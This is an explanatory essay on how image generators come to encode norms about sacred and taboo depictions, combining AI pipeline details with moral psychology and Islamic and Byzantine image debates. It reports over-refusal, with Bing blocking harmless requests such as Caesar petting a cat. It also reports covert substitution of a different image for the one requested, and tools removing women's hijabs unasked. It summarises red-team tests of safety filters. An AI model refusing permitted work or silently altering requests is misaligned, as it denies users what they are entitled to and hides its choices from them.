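# Whose Norms of Sacredness and Taboo Image Generators Encode

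## What does it mean for an image generator to have norms about the sacred?

In February 2026 the chatbot Grok refused to draw the Prophet Muhammad, according to Al Bawaba's *Laura Loomer asks Grok to generate AI image of Prophet Muhammad* (2026). Later that year Guardian journalists asked Grok to remove the hijab from a picture of a woman, and it did, as Young reported in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (2026).

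An image generator is a program that turns a written request, or prompt, into a picture. Many also edit users' own pictures. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the output of the company's own tools at 4 billion images a week. A small number of companies therefore decide what a great many pictures can show and how they will look. Some of those pictures touch on religion, where people disagree about what anyone may depict at all. Catholics expect to see Jesus painted on the wall of a church, while most Muslims hold that nobody should paint Muhammad. However a generator responds to a request for either picture, the result will fit some people's rules better than others'.

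Something is sacred when a community holds that it deserves reverence and will not treat it as ordinary or trade it for ordinary goods. A taboo is a prohibition whose breach people find defiling or outrageous, whether or not it harms anyone. Offense is a person's reaction to such a breach. The person judges, usually with some feeling, that a picture insults or degrades something that deserves respect. A program cannot measure offense directly from a picture file, so developers who want to avoid it have to ask people or guess. The people they ask are called annotators or raters, and a company or research team pays or recruits them to judge content, such as whether an image is offensive.

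### From a typed request to a picture

An image generator is usually several programs run in sequence, and a norm (a written or unwritten rule about what one may do) can enter at any of them.

An image generator's norms begin with its training. A developer gathers a huge number of captioned images, largely from the web, and a model learns which visual patterns go with which words. For many generators, engineers add random noise to the training pictures, and the model learns to remove it using the captions as a guide. The trained model can then start from pure noise and a new caption and produce a new picture. That picture still depends on the training images. If nearly every picture captioned "bride" shows a white dress, a request for a bride with no further description will probably produce one in white.

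Developers also discard many of the images they collect. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), which describes a model that both interprets and generates images, starts with over 200 million web images and keeps 140 million. It first removes small and heavily compressed files, then images that score below 60 on ArtiMuse, a model that grades how attractive a picture is, and finally images with poor technical quality. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) uses the same cutoff of 60. An attractiveness cutoff contains no rule about religion, but if the grading model scores cheap devotional prints below museum paintings, the generator will learn to depict gods mostly from museum paintings, even though no one decided that it should.

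Safety filters involve more deliberate choices. *Mage-Flow* (2026) started with roughly 10 billion image-text pairs and removed, among other things, images that were "unsafe, or visually unsuitable". Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) dropped "unsafe, violent, or low-quality images". Someone has to decide what those adjectives cover, including whether they apply to a crucifixion, which is plainly a violent scene.

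There is good evidence that such filters skew what remains. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety document for an earlier generator, reports that images of women made up a disproportionate share of what its broad filters for sexual imagery removed. OpenAI loosened those filters and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the model's bias against drawing women. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a different filter, which uses a model called CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image and discards the poor matches. This filter was more likely to discard content about marginalized identities or non-Western regions, and some groups that were already scarce lost a larger share than others. Those results concern identities and regions, so they bear only indirectly on sacred images, though most of the world's Hindus, Buddhists and Muslims live in non-Western regions.

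Captions also matter, and models now often write them. *LLaDA-Image* has its captioning models describe each picture from its visible content alone. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* lets the captioning model use the original web text, so a picture of a dog can be captioned "Corgi Dog". The difference could be considerable for religious pictures. A captioning model given only the image may write "woman in a blue robe" where the web page named the Virgin Mary, and a generator rarely trained on a figure and its name together has little chance of learning to connect them.

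After this first training, developers commonly tune the generator on preferences. They collect pairs of pictures, have a rater pick the better one, and adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. The model therefore learns the rater's taste, and the rater need not be a person. *Di3PO* (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 "act as a human rater" to vet its pairs. Gemini only checked that the two backgrounds matched and that the lettering differed, which required no judgment about the sacred. The same method would work just as well for a question such as "is this disrespectful?".

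### The model that rewrites the request

Often a language model rewrites the user's prompt into a longer one before the generator receives it. With DALL·E 3, GPT-4 added details to vague requests and removed the names of public figures. Programmers could see these changes, but ordinary users could not. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes a 2024 AlgorithmWatch experiment on how three generators drew German candidates for the European Parliament. A German sentence about the candidate Hannah Neumann giving a speech became an English one about "a blonde female politician". A seven-word prompt about Martin Häusling having dinner with his staff became a paragraph that seated a Middle-Eastern woman, a Hispanic man, a Black woman and a South Asian man at his table.

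Some of an image generator's treatment of the sacred follows written instructions. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* describes the instructions ChatGPT used to prepare prompts, which included first translating every non-English request into English. Translation alone can change a sacred subject. Hindus use the word *murti* for an image in which a deity is present to its worshippers, and the English words "statue" and "idol" mean something else.

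The crowd at Häusling's table probably had a similar origin. OpenAI had found that people in its trial images tended to be white, young and female, so it tuned the prompt rewriting to describe more varied people. That is a decision about values, and OpenAI conceded in the system card that the result might not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture". *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) treats the rewriting step as a source of bias in its own right.

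Human choices can also shape a prompt rewriter. In *PromptEnhancer* (2025), a language model wrote several candidate rewrites for each simulated prompt, an image model generated images from them, and people chose among the results. The final training set held 485,119 examples. A rewriter built this way will favour what those people found well made or fitting.

### Blocklists, classifiers and the written policy

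Safety checks around the generator enforce a content policy, the developer's written rules on what users may generate. The crudest check is a blocklist, a list of words or names that stops any request containing them. A subtler check is a safety classifier, a model trained on examples labelled by people or other models to label a prompt or an image as allowed or disallowed.

404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported in September 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Image Creator blocked every prompt containing "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", including one for Julius Caesar petting a cat. It accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" alone, as well as Caligula, Nero and Commodus. It blocked Hitler and Stalin but allowed Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler. Blocking a full name but allowing either half of it is consistent with a keyword list, though Microsoft did not confirm the cause. A spokesperson said only that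 the company was taking "a measured approach" and might block prompts that people did not perceive as harmful. Bing's terms forbade sex, violence, gore and hate speech, none of which the cat prompt involved. Refusing a request that the developer's own policy allows is known as over-refusal. It makes norms hard to infer from refusals, because a generator may block a subject that nobody at the company holds sacred, as was presumably the case with Julius Caesar.

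Newer systems use models that assess the whole request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that first checks the request against policy, and a second model that examines the text and any uploaded picture, then the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the previous version on 3,112 images made with prompts that OpenAI had designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged 685 of the images to be violations. The prompt check caught 77.2% of those, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%.

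A system refuses when it declines to make or edit an image, whether the model itself declines or a filter blocks the request or the result. These can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* describes an early test of DALL·E 3 with 500 prompts meant to produce images of famous people without naming them. The chat model turned down 33.8% and the output classifier stopped another 29.0%.

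An image generator can also withhold a picture without refusing the request. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to turn a disallowed request into a safe one, so the user gets a different picture from the one they asked for. In that mode, 6.7% of the images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% without it. If someone asked for a mocking image of a saint and received a respectful one, a count of refusals would miss the substitution.

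OpenAI's tests for Images 2.5 include a category called "Other (e.g., religious figures)", and a note lists religious satire among the things that "should be protected against", though many people would call satire of religion a right. For the model that OpenAI calls Sunburst, 74.5% of the hostile prompts in this category produced an image that passed as safe, 23.9% were blocked, and 1.64% produced a violation that reached the user. These results are weak evidence about how the model treats religion, because the category also includes compromising pictures of real people and attempts to trick the system. The card also doesn't define which depictions of a religious figure count as unsafe.

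### Refusals, compliance and defaults

Outsiders rarely see an image generator's data or filters, so they have to infer its norms from its behaviour. A generator can encode a norm in what it refuses, what it produces without objection, and what it draws when the request leaves the choice open.

Compliance is easier to overlook than refusal because the user simply gets the picture. But comparing the two on similar requests can show where a generator's limits are. Grok removed a hijab but declined to remove a dress, which puts its limit at nudity. Many people would set the same limit, but for a woman who covers her hair as a religious duty, removing the hijab already goes too far. No one can tell from the picture alone whether someone decided to allow the request or nobody had thought about it.

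Defaults are harder to avoid than either, because a picture of someone praying has to show a posture and a setting, which a written answer about prayer can leave out. OpenAI acknowledged that DALL·E 3 tended to take "a Western point-of-view" by default. Defaults also affect religious dress. In the AlgorithmWatch experiment, the generators consistently drew some women in headscarves based only on their names. Kayser-Bril published the 8,700 images but did not attempt a count, so it is hard to say how common this was. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* describes image tools that did the reverse, removing a woman's hijab when the user had not asked for it and giving no option to keep it.

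A generator encodes a norm when its behaviour follows a pattern that someone could write down as a rule, and that pattern comes from the data, people and instructions behind the system. This definition doesn't depend on what the model believes. When Grok's image feature was new, it depicted the Prophet Muhammad holding a bomb, as described in The Guardian's *Grok doesn't reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*, while ChatGPT refused such prompts and cited its terms of service. By February 2026 Grok was refusing too, citing a near-universal Islamic consensus against such images. Generators are partly random and two news reports are not a controlled comparison, but the most likely explanation is that Grok's developer, xAI, changed a model, a filter or an instruction. Grok's stated reason is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model could have written the same account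 of Muslim teaching to explain a block that came from a list of forbidden names.

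## Why do some images offend people when no one is hurt?

A drawing of the Prophet Muhammad causes no physical injury or financial loss, yet many Muslims consider it a serious wrong. Psychologists have argued for decades over how to explain judgments like this. Some think people have moral concerns besides harm, including purity, the worry that bodies, souls or sacred things can be degraded or contaminated. Others think people who condemn such a drawing do perceive a victim, even when an outsider sees none. A developer who asks raters only whether a picture is harmful is taking a side in this argument, probably without knowing it.

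### Three kinds of moral reason

The anthropologist Richard Shweder proposed that people reason about morality in three ways, which he called the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) explains the differences. In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences, and moral rules deal with harm, rights and justice. In the ethics of community, a person has a role in a larger group and owes it duty, respect and obedience. In the ethics of divinity, a person is a spiritual being who should stay pure, and disgusting or degrading acts are wrong even if they harm nobody else. Examples include Hindu rules about pollution and the food and sex taboos in Leviticus.

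Suppose someone makes a mocking picture of a saint. Under the ethics of autonomy, the picture is wrong only if it hurts somebody or violates their rights, for example by stirring up violence against believers. Under the ethics of community, it is wrong because it insults someone whom the group has a duty to honour. Under the ethics of divinity, it is wrong because it degrades something holy, even if its maker never shows it to anyone.

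Shweder's scheme grew out of research he and two colleagues published in 1987, which also appears as his *Culture and moral development* (2012). They interviewed Brahmin and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in India, and Jewish and Christian families in a university neighbourhood of Chicago. The Indian groups treated rules about food, clothing and sex roles as binding on everyone, while the Americans thought some of them were only local custom. For instance, Brahmins considered it immoral for a son to cut his hair or eat meat in the ten days after his father's death.

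Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist who held that moral rules always concern harm, rights or justice, was not convinced. One of the rules in the study forbade widows to eat fish. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish increases a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Unlike the Americans, the Indians therefore saw a victim. Turiel thought both groups might have had the same morality of harm and disagreed only about the effects of eating fish.

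### Harmless offenses in Brazil and the United States

Haidt and colleagues designed their study to answer Turiel. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife, a poor city in the northeast, and Porto Alegre, a wealthier one in the far south. In each city they interviewed 60 adults aged 19 to 26 and 60 children aged 10 to 12. Half of each group were well-off and half were poorer.

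The researchers wrote five stories that they expected people to find offensive but harmless. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In another, a son breaks a promise to his dying mother that he would visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister hide and kiss each other passionately. In the last story, which only adults heard, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. The researchers set every story in private because Turiel had argued that burning a flag in public harms the people who have to watch.

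After each story the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, whether it would bother the listener to see the act, and whether the person should be stopped or punished. The interviewer also described one country where people often do this and another where they never do, and asked whether one of the customs was bad. Someone who wants the act stopped and thinks it wrong even where it is customary treats it as a moral violation rather than a breach of local manners.

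The table shows the average percentage of the five stories that adults in each group judged in each way.

| Adults | Someone is harmed | It would bother me | Stop or punish | Wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 40 | 61 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, students | 41 | 50 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 51 | 63 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35 | 44 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 34 | 73 | 63 | 63 |
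| Philadelphia, students | 28 | 65 | 19 | 14 |

The gap between social classes was mostly larger than the gap between cities, which surprised the researchers. Students in Philadelphia had more in common with Brazilian students than with poorer people in their own city. Differences between cities were weak among adults but much stronger among children. Poorer children in Recife judged the actions in 93% of the stories to be wrong everywhere, compared with 25% for well-off children in Philadelphia.

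To test Turiel's explanation, Haidt and colleagues excluded every answer in which the person had mentioned harm or had not been bothered. Poorer adults in Recife still called 76% of the remaining cases wrong everywhere, compared with 10% for Philadelphia students. Different beliefs about who gets hurt therefore cannot easily explain the gap, at least if people's answers about harm reflect what they believe.

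The flag story is the most relevant to images, since a flag is cloth that matters because of what it represents. None of the Philadelphia students wanted the woman stopped or punished, but 50% of the poorer adults in the same city did, as did 63% of those in Recife.

The study's results for adults are harder to compare across cities than those for children. The researchers recruited all the children through schools, but they found adults outside a McDonald's in Philadelphia, at a night school in Recife, and among the maids and gardeners of students' families in Porto Alegre. Another weakness is that class coincided with race in Philadelphia, where the well-off participants were white and the poorer ones Black. However, the class gap also appeared in Porto Alegre, where everyone in the sample was white.

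A more important limit on what the study shows about sacred images is that few people gave reasons from the ethics of divinity. Only 12% of the adults' explanations mentioned things like disgust, sin or human dignity, and such reasons were the most common kind only for the chicken story. People who condemned the acts tended to talk about respect and duty, or repeated the rule. The study is good evidence that many people condemn acts they consider harmless, but much weaker evidence about holiness, because none of the stories involved a god or a religious object.

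### Measuring purity

Haidt and the psychologist Craig Joseph continued this line of work in moral foundations theory, introduced in 2004. According to the theory, people everywhere can feel a small number of basic moral concerns, and each culture builds its morality on them, relying on some more than others. The original list was care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers measured these with a questionnaire, but a short version did not work the same way across 27 countries.

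Atari, Haidt and colleagues therefore built a new version of the questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the people psychologists usually study. The new version splits fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that people should get what they have earned). It has 36 statements, six for each of the six foundations, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each describes them. The researchers chose the final statements after surveying 3,902 people in 19 countries, including Egypt, Japan, Kenya, Peru, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

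These purity scores also help predict how offensive people find a piece of content, so it is worth knowing what the six purity statements ask. A person scores high on purity by agreeing that:

- chastity is an important virtue
- people who stay virgins until marriage deserve admiration
- an acquaintance's unusual but harmless sexual fetish would make them uneasy
- the body is like a temple with something sacred inside it
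- natural medicines are better than chemically identical artificial ones
- casual swearing is upsetting

Half of the scale's statements are about sex. Only one uses the word "sacred", and none mentions a god, a ritual or a picture. A factor loading measures how closely answers to a statement follow the trait that the statements are meant to share. The loadings for chastity and virginity were 0.84 and 0.79, but the loading for the body as a temple was only 0.21, and that statement was more closely related to authority. The scale therefore seems to measure largely sexual restraint, and someone could score low on it and still be outraged by a cartoon of Muhammad.

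Average purity scores ranged from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt. Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Nigeria scored 3.8 or above, while Chile, New Zealand, Argentina and Japan scored below 2.7. Of the six foundations, purity correlated most strongly with a country's cultural distance from the United States (0.43), followed by loyalty (0.25).

Religion mattered even more. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Religious affiliation accounted for about 46% of the variation in purity scores and 24% in loyalty scores, again the second-highest share. Purity was also the foundation most closely associated with self-reported religiosity, while care had a slightly negative association after adjusting for the other foundations.

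Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing countries' averages. A scale has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in the same way in every group, and researchers commonly accept failures in up to 25% of the values they check. Purity was the only foundation over this limit. In 39.5% of the checks for purity, people in different countries with the same underlying level of concern gave different answers. The statement about the body as a temple contributed most to this problem, and it is the only purity statement about something sacred.

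The sample also leaves out much of the religious world. The 19 countries did not include India, and the researchers dropped the 14 Hindus and 91 Buddhists from their religious comparison because there were too few of them. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) also reports the researchers' caveat that all participants had enough education to fill in an online survey. Leaving out less educated people could be a serious omission, given how much class mattered in 1993.

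### Why a likeness can feel like the real thing

A picture of a thing can provoke some of the same feelings as the thing itself. Sympathetic magic, early anthropologists' name for a way of thinking they found in many traditional cultures, may be part of the reason. It has a law of contagion, by which things that have touched stay connected, and a law of similarity, by which "the image equals the object". Under the law of similarity, burning a doll is thought to hurt the person it resembles.

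Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, found a good deal of magical thinking in all 50 Americans they studied. Participants turned down good fudge shaped like dog feces and threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked. According to Nemeroff and Rozin's chapter in Rosengren, Johnson and Harris's *Imagining the Impossible* (2000), the participants aimed between the eyes and did worse with a photograph of John F. Kennedy than with one of Hitler.

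Words had a similar effect. Participants watched someone pour sugar from a commercial box into two clean bottles, then labeled one as sucrose and the other as sodium cyanide, a poison. Many were reluctant to drink sugar water from the bottle labeled cyanide, even though they had chosen where to put the label, and they admitted the feeling made no sense. In a later experiment, people hesitated even when the label said the contents were *not* cyanide.

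According to Nemeroff and Rozin, magical thinking ranges from an explicit belief that a culture teaches to a vague feeling that the person would disown if asked. So a Catholic who would hate to tear up a picture of the Virgin Mary need not believe that doing so would hurt Mary.

Later research found the effect in other settings, though not equally in everyone. King, Burton and colleagues (2007) found that how hard people found it to throw darts at a picture of a baby depended on a combination of their mood and how much they relied on intuition. The psychologist Bruce Hood reported to the Bial Foundation (2012) that people reacted emotionally to a video of a beloved object being destroyed, even though they knew the destruction was pretend.

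Hood's result is probably the most relevant to image generators, whose pictures also show things that never happened. If people respond similarly to generated images, labelling a picture of a desecrated temple as artificial would not stop it from offending them, just as the label "not cyanide" did not make the sugar appetizing. But this is only a reasonable guess, because none of these experiments used religious images and most of the participants were American.

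### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

A picture can also offend by treating something sacred as ordinary, even if nothing in it is disgusting. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, describe sacred values as ones that a community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to compare them with ordinary values. A taboo trade-off is a choice that weighs the two against each other, often by putting a price on something sacred. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, give the example of asking parents what their children are worth in money, which people find offensive as well as hard to answer.

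According to Tetlock and colleagues, people who see someone breach a sacred value respond with moral outrage. They think badly of the offender's character, feel anger and contempt, and want to punish the offender and sometimes those who fail to do so. People who have merely considered a forbidden thought can feel tainted by it and then try to reaffirm their loyalty to the group. The researchers call this moral cleansing.

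One of their experiments used "heretical counterfactuals", their term for what-if claims that apply everyday cause and effect to sacred stories. One such claim was that if Joseph had left Mary, Jesus would have grown up with one parent and had a different personality. Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject such claims, and to engage in moral cleansing after only thinking about them. The researchers put Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, which invited readers to imagine Muhammad in the company of prostitutes, in the same category.

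Many prompts about religious figures are what-if claims too. An image of Jesus in a hamburger advertisement uses a sacred figure to sell food, but a filter for nudity and gore would not block it because it contains neither. Moral cleansing could also affect the people who rate such images. If merely considering a forbidden idea makes believers feel tainted, a devout rater may judge the next image more harshly or quit.

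Sacred values need not be religious. Tetlock and colleagues count racial equality among them, and in their experiments committed egalitarians were the angriest at people who used racial statistics to make decisions. A generator that refuses to draw racist caricatures but draws caricatures mocking saints may therefore be protecting one community's sacred values and ignoring another's. Many people would reply that racist pictures do real harm and mocking a saint does not, which makes the dispute about harm again.

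It is less clear how firmly people hold these values. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. Raters might likewise judge the same picture differently depending on whether the form describes it as satire, education or advertising.

### Do people see a victim after all?

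The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein are the best-known critics of the idea that purity is a separate part of morality. They argue that people judge acts against a mental template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The more closely an act seems to match that template, the more immoral it seems. The harm only has to seem real to the person judging. The victim could be a child who might see the picture, a nation or somebody's soul, so a believer who says that blasphemy endangers souls is sincerely talking about harm.

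In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward reported five studies in which supposedly victimless acts made people think of victims and suffering, even when they had to answer quickly. This counts against the view that people feel disgust first and invent a victim later to justify it, because inventing one should take time. If the critics are right, the chicken story is harmless in the researcher's view but perhaps not in the participant's.

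They also object to the word "purity". *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2023), by Gray, Schein and two colleagues, reviewed how researchers had used the word and found about nine different meanings, from respecting God to not eating revolting food. It concluded that the main thing the examples share is the absence of obvious harm to another person, which is a poor way to define anything. Gray and Jonathan Keeney had argued in 2015 that the purity stories in many experiments, such as one about sex with a dead chicken, were stranger and less serious than the harm stories, so people may have been reacting to how weird they were.

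These criticisms still partly apply to the new questionnaire. It is not obvious why swearing and natural medicine should be grouped with virginity under purity, and there is only weak statistical support for doing so. The statement about swearing was related almost as closely to loyalty as to purity, and the one about medicine almost as closely to equality.

Moral foundations researchers reply that the 1993 study had already asked everyone whether the act hurt anyone, and that the differences remained when Haidt and colleagues removed every case in which the answer was yes. These researchers also accept that people talk about harm, but doubt that it is always the reason for the judgment. One child who condemned the woman in the flag story explained, hesitantly, that the flag might clog the drain. Similarly, in experiments on contagion, people often cite the health risk when they refuse juice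 that a cockroach has been in, but they still refuse it when they know that the cockroach was sterile. Haidt and colleagues therefore proposed that condemning an act can make people see harm in it, as well as the reverse.

The results from Atari and colleagues are also hard to explain if purity is just a form of concern for victims. Answers to the six purity statements were reasonably consistent in all 19 countries. Purity also rose steeply with religiosity and care did not, although the two should relate to religion in similar ways if they were the same concern.

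The critics seem to be right that "purity" is a loose collection of concerns, and a researcher interested in sacred images would do better to ask about those images directly than to rely on a purity score. Their claim that perceived harm explains all condemnation is less convincing. Evidence that people quickly think of victims does not show that they object because of those victims. The critics also define harm broadly enough to include damage to souls and nations. Under that definition, the two camps agree about most of what people condemn, and much of the remaining dispute is about whether the thought of harm comes first.

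### Can a question about harm detect sacrilege?

For someone writing a rating form, the order of people's thoughts matters less than whether their answers can be used to tell what they condemn. The 1993 interviews are useful here because the same people answered questions about harm, offense and wrongness.

Haidt and colleagues checked how often people's answers about whether an act was harmful, and whether it bothered them, matched their answers about whether it was wrong everywhere. In the four groups that mostly took a permissive view (the students in all three cities and the well-off children in Philadelphia), harm matched wrongness 66% of the time and being bothered matched it 55% of the time. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, the figures were 56% for harm and 70% for being bothered. Asking about harm is therefore a better guide to what people consider wrong among those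 similar to the people who designed the question than among those most likely to object.

Asking only about harm can hide moral disagreement. Among adults in Recife, students and poorer participants saw harm in nearly the same share of the stories (41% and 40%), but the students judged 26% of the stories wrong everywhere, compared with 70% for the poorer participants.

The flag story gives a similar result. Across all the adults, 34% wanted the woman stopped or punished, but at most 20% named any victim, even though the researchers accepted the woman herself, "the country" and the flag as victims. So at least about two-fifths of those who wanted her stopped or punished named no victim.

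Gray and Schein could fairly answer that a spoken yes or no is a crude measure of something people perceive intuitively and by degrees. A form with the question "how harmful is this, to anyone or anything, including God or a community?" might work better, but only because the wording lets raters report sacrilege as a kind of harm. Without such wording, each rater has to guess whether sacrilege counts as harmful.

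Asking whether a picture is offensive has the opposite problem of blocking too much. The Philadelphia students said 65% of the acts would bother them, a higher share than poorer adults in either Brazilian city reported, but they wanted only 19% stopped or punished. A developer who blocked everything that bothered these students would refuse many things they thought people should be free to do.

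## Which images do religious traditions restrict, and why?

Two raters may both call a picture sacrilegious for different reasons. One might think that nobody should paint the Prophet Muhammad, while the other objects only because the painter mocked him.

Religious traditions restrict images in at least five ways. Some rules forbid likenesses of living or divine beings in general, and some forbid depictions of a particular figure. Other rules allow the figure but dictate its form, limit who may see the picture, or forbid people to degrade an otherwise acceptable image. One picture can break several of these rules at once. People inside each tradition have also disputed or ignored its rules, so generalizing about what "Muslims" or "Hindus" allow is risky.

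### Making likenesses at all

Aniconism means avoiding or forbidding images of divine or revered beings, or of living things in general. Its best-known source is the Second Commandment, in which God tells the Israelites not to make a graven image or a likeness of anything in heaven or on earth, and not to bow down to them. The aim is to prevent idolatry, which is giving an object the worship owed to God.

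Readers have long disagreed about whether the commandment forbids all likenesses or only those that people might worship. In the Bible, God also orders two golden cherubim for the lid of the Ark of the Covenant. In the third century, Jews in Dura-Europos, in what is now Syria, covered the walls of their synagogue with paintings of Moses and other biblical figures.

The Qur'an repeatedly condemns idol worship, but Christie notes in *Images of Muhammad* that it contains no explicit ban on depicting living things. The stricter rules come from the hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. In one of them, God challenges image-makers on the Day of Judgment to bring their creations to life, and they cannot. The objection here is that the maker imitates God's work as creator, which is separate from the fear of idolatry. In another hadith, Muhammad objects to a curtain with pictures on it, and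 his wife Aisha turns it into cushions, which he uses. Many jurists concluded that a picture is less objectionable when people sit on it than when it hangs where someone might revere it.

Muslims have argued about how widely these reports apply. According to Smarthistory's *Images of the Prophet Muhammad*, artists put no figures in mosques or copies of the Qur'an, and they represent God with lamps, clouds or calligraphy. But Muslim painters illustrated histories and poems with people, including prophets such as Abraham and Moses. Western art historians of the early 20th century helped spread the idea that Islam forbids figures altogether, despite thousands of counterexamples.

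Christians in the Byzantine Empire also fought over religious images. In 754 the emperor Constantine V assembled 338 bishops, who condemned them. Their main argument, preserved in Medieval Sourcebook's *Iconoclastic Council, 754*, relied on the doctrine that Christ is one person with two natures, divine and human, which nobody may blend or separate. The bishops argued that anyone who paints Christ inevitably does one or the other. A painter who claims to show the whole Christ blends the two natures by trying to depict God, who has no visible form, while a painter who claims to show only Christ's body separates it from his divinity.

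The bishops accepted only one image of Christ, the bread and wine of the Eucharist, which he had chosen himself and which does not look like a person. Their argument about Christ's two natures did not apply to Mary and the saints, who were only human, so the bishops said that it was an insult to use "common dead matter" to portray people who now live in glory.

About 350 bishops reversed this decision in 787 at the Second Council of Nicaea, which the empress Irene had called. In their decree, available in Medieval Sourcebook's *Decree of Second Council of Nicea, 787*, they argued from the same doctrine that if God really became a man, people could see him, and painting him affirms that his body was real. To answer the charge of idolatry, they distinguished reverence, which people may show to an icon with candles and incense, from worship, which belongs to God alone. They held that the honour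 paid to an image passes to the person it represents.

The decree did not directly answer the argument that a painter must either blend or separate Christ's natures. *Religious Reason and Secular Affect* (Mahmood, 2009) describes how later defenders of icons did. The patriarch Nikephoros pointed out that a man and his portrait do not share a definition, since art only imitates the appearance of its model. An icon shares only a name and a relationship with Christ. This seems a good answer, because the bishops of 754 had assumed that a picture must contain the nature of whatever it shows.

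Byzantine rulers banned icons again from 814 to 843, but the council's decrees of 787 were the standard policy after that, according to Art of the Middle Ages' *The Second Council of Nicaea on icons*. Many Protestants later removed images from their churches, citing the same commandment as the bishops of 754.

### Depicting Muhammad

Muslims who object to any picture of Muhammad often give the same reason as for the general rule. Imam Yusuf Abdulle of the Islamic Association of North America told the Star Tribune (*Hamline University lands at center of academic freedom debate over Islamic artwork*) that Islam forbids drawing prophets and angels, partly so that people will not idolize anyone but God. The danger of idolatry is greater with Muhammad because Muslims revere him deeply while insisting that he was only human. Christie also cites respect for him as a reason.

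Yet Muslims have painted Muhammad since the 13th century. The art historian Christiane Gruber (2023), in *Islamic paintings of the Prophet Muhammad are an important Piece of History*, compares two examples. The first is from a copy of the Muslim statesman Rashid al-Din's world history, made in Tabriz, Iran, in the early 14th century. It shows Muhammad's face as the angel Gabriel brings him the first words of the Qur'an. The second is from a six-volume life of the Prophet made in Istanbul in 1595–96, which contains more than 800 paintings. It shows Muhammad praying on the mountain where the revelations began, with a white veil over his face and flames around his whole body.

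The veil and the flames became common between 1400 and 1600. Artists may have grown uneasy about showing Muhammad's face. Christie interprets the veil this way, and points to a Persian painting from about 1575 in which Muhammad wears one but the angels around him do not. Gruber emphasizes the influence of Sufism, the mystical tradition in Islam, whose followers thought of Muhammad as a being of light. On her account, the artists meant to show a beauty too bright to look at. These explanations could both be right, since believers may hide something because they revere it.

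Gruber gives later examples in *An Academic Is Fired Over a Medieval Painting of the Prophet Muhammad*, an essay in New Lines Magazine. Some artists went on painting Muhammad's face after the 16th century, and 19th-century Persian pictures of him and his family are labelled "sacred icons" in their inscriptions. In a Tehran market, Gruber bought a greeting card that showed him without a veil. In 2008 the Iranian government commissioned a five-storey mural of Muhammad riding towards paradise, according to Graham-Harrison's *Drawing the prophet* (2015).

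The summary people often give, that Shia Muslims allow pictures of Muhammad and Sunni Muslims forbid them, is roughly true of recent practice, as such images are most common in Shia Iran. But Murad III, who commissioned the Istanbul biography, was Sunni, and in 2012 a mural of Muhammad on horseback appeared in Cairo, a mostly Sunni city, during Egypt's revolutionary turmoil. Smarthistory connects the spread of stricter views to the teachings of Muhammad Ibn 'Abd al-Wahhab, an 18th-century Arabian reformer, and to the Saudi wealth that later promoted them, though other Muslim communities had held strict views long before that.

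Paintings of Muhammad show that Muslims have not always and everywhere refused to depict him. They are weaker evidence of what most Muslims thought, because rulers and other wealthy patrons paid for the early ones. The early paintings were also book illustrations, surrounded by text and held by one reader at a time. An artist who accepted such a picture might still have objected to a poster of it, or to an image file that anyone can copy.

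### The dispute at Hamline University

Muslims disagreed publicly about the Tabriz painting after an art history class in October 2022. Erika López Prater, who taught part-time at Hamline University in Minnesota, showed it along with a later picture of Muhammad wearing a veil. She warned the class beforehand and let students opt out. One student, Aram Wedatalla, complained that showing the images disrespected her and her religion.

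A university vice president called the class exercise "undeniably inconsiderate, disrespectful and Islamophobic", and Hamline cancelled López Prater's contract for the spring. A Hamline professor who teaches Islam defended the paintings in the student newspaper, which took the piece down two days later. The next day, the university's president and vice president told all employees that respect for the observant Muslim students "should have superseded academic freedom".

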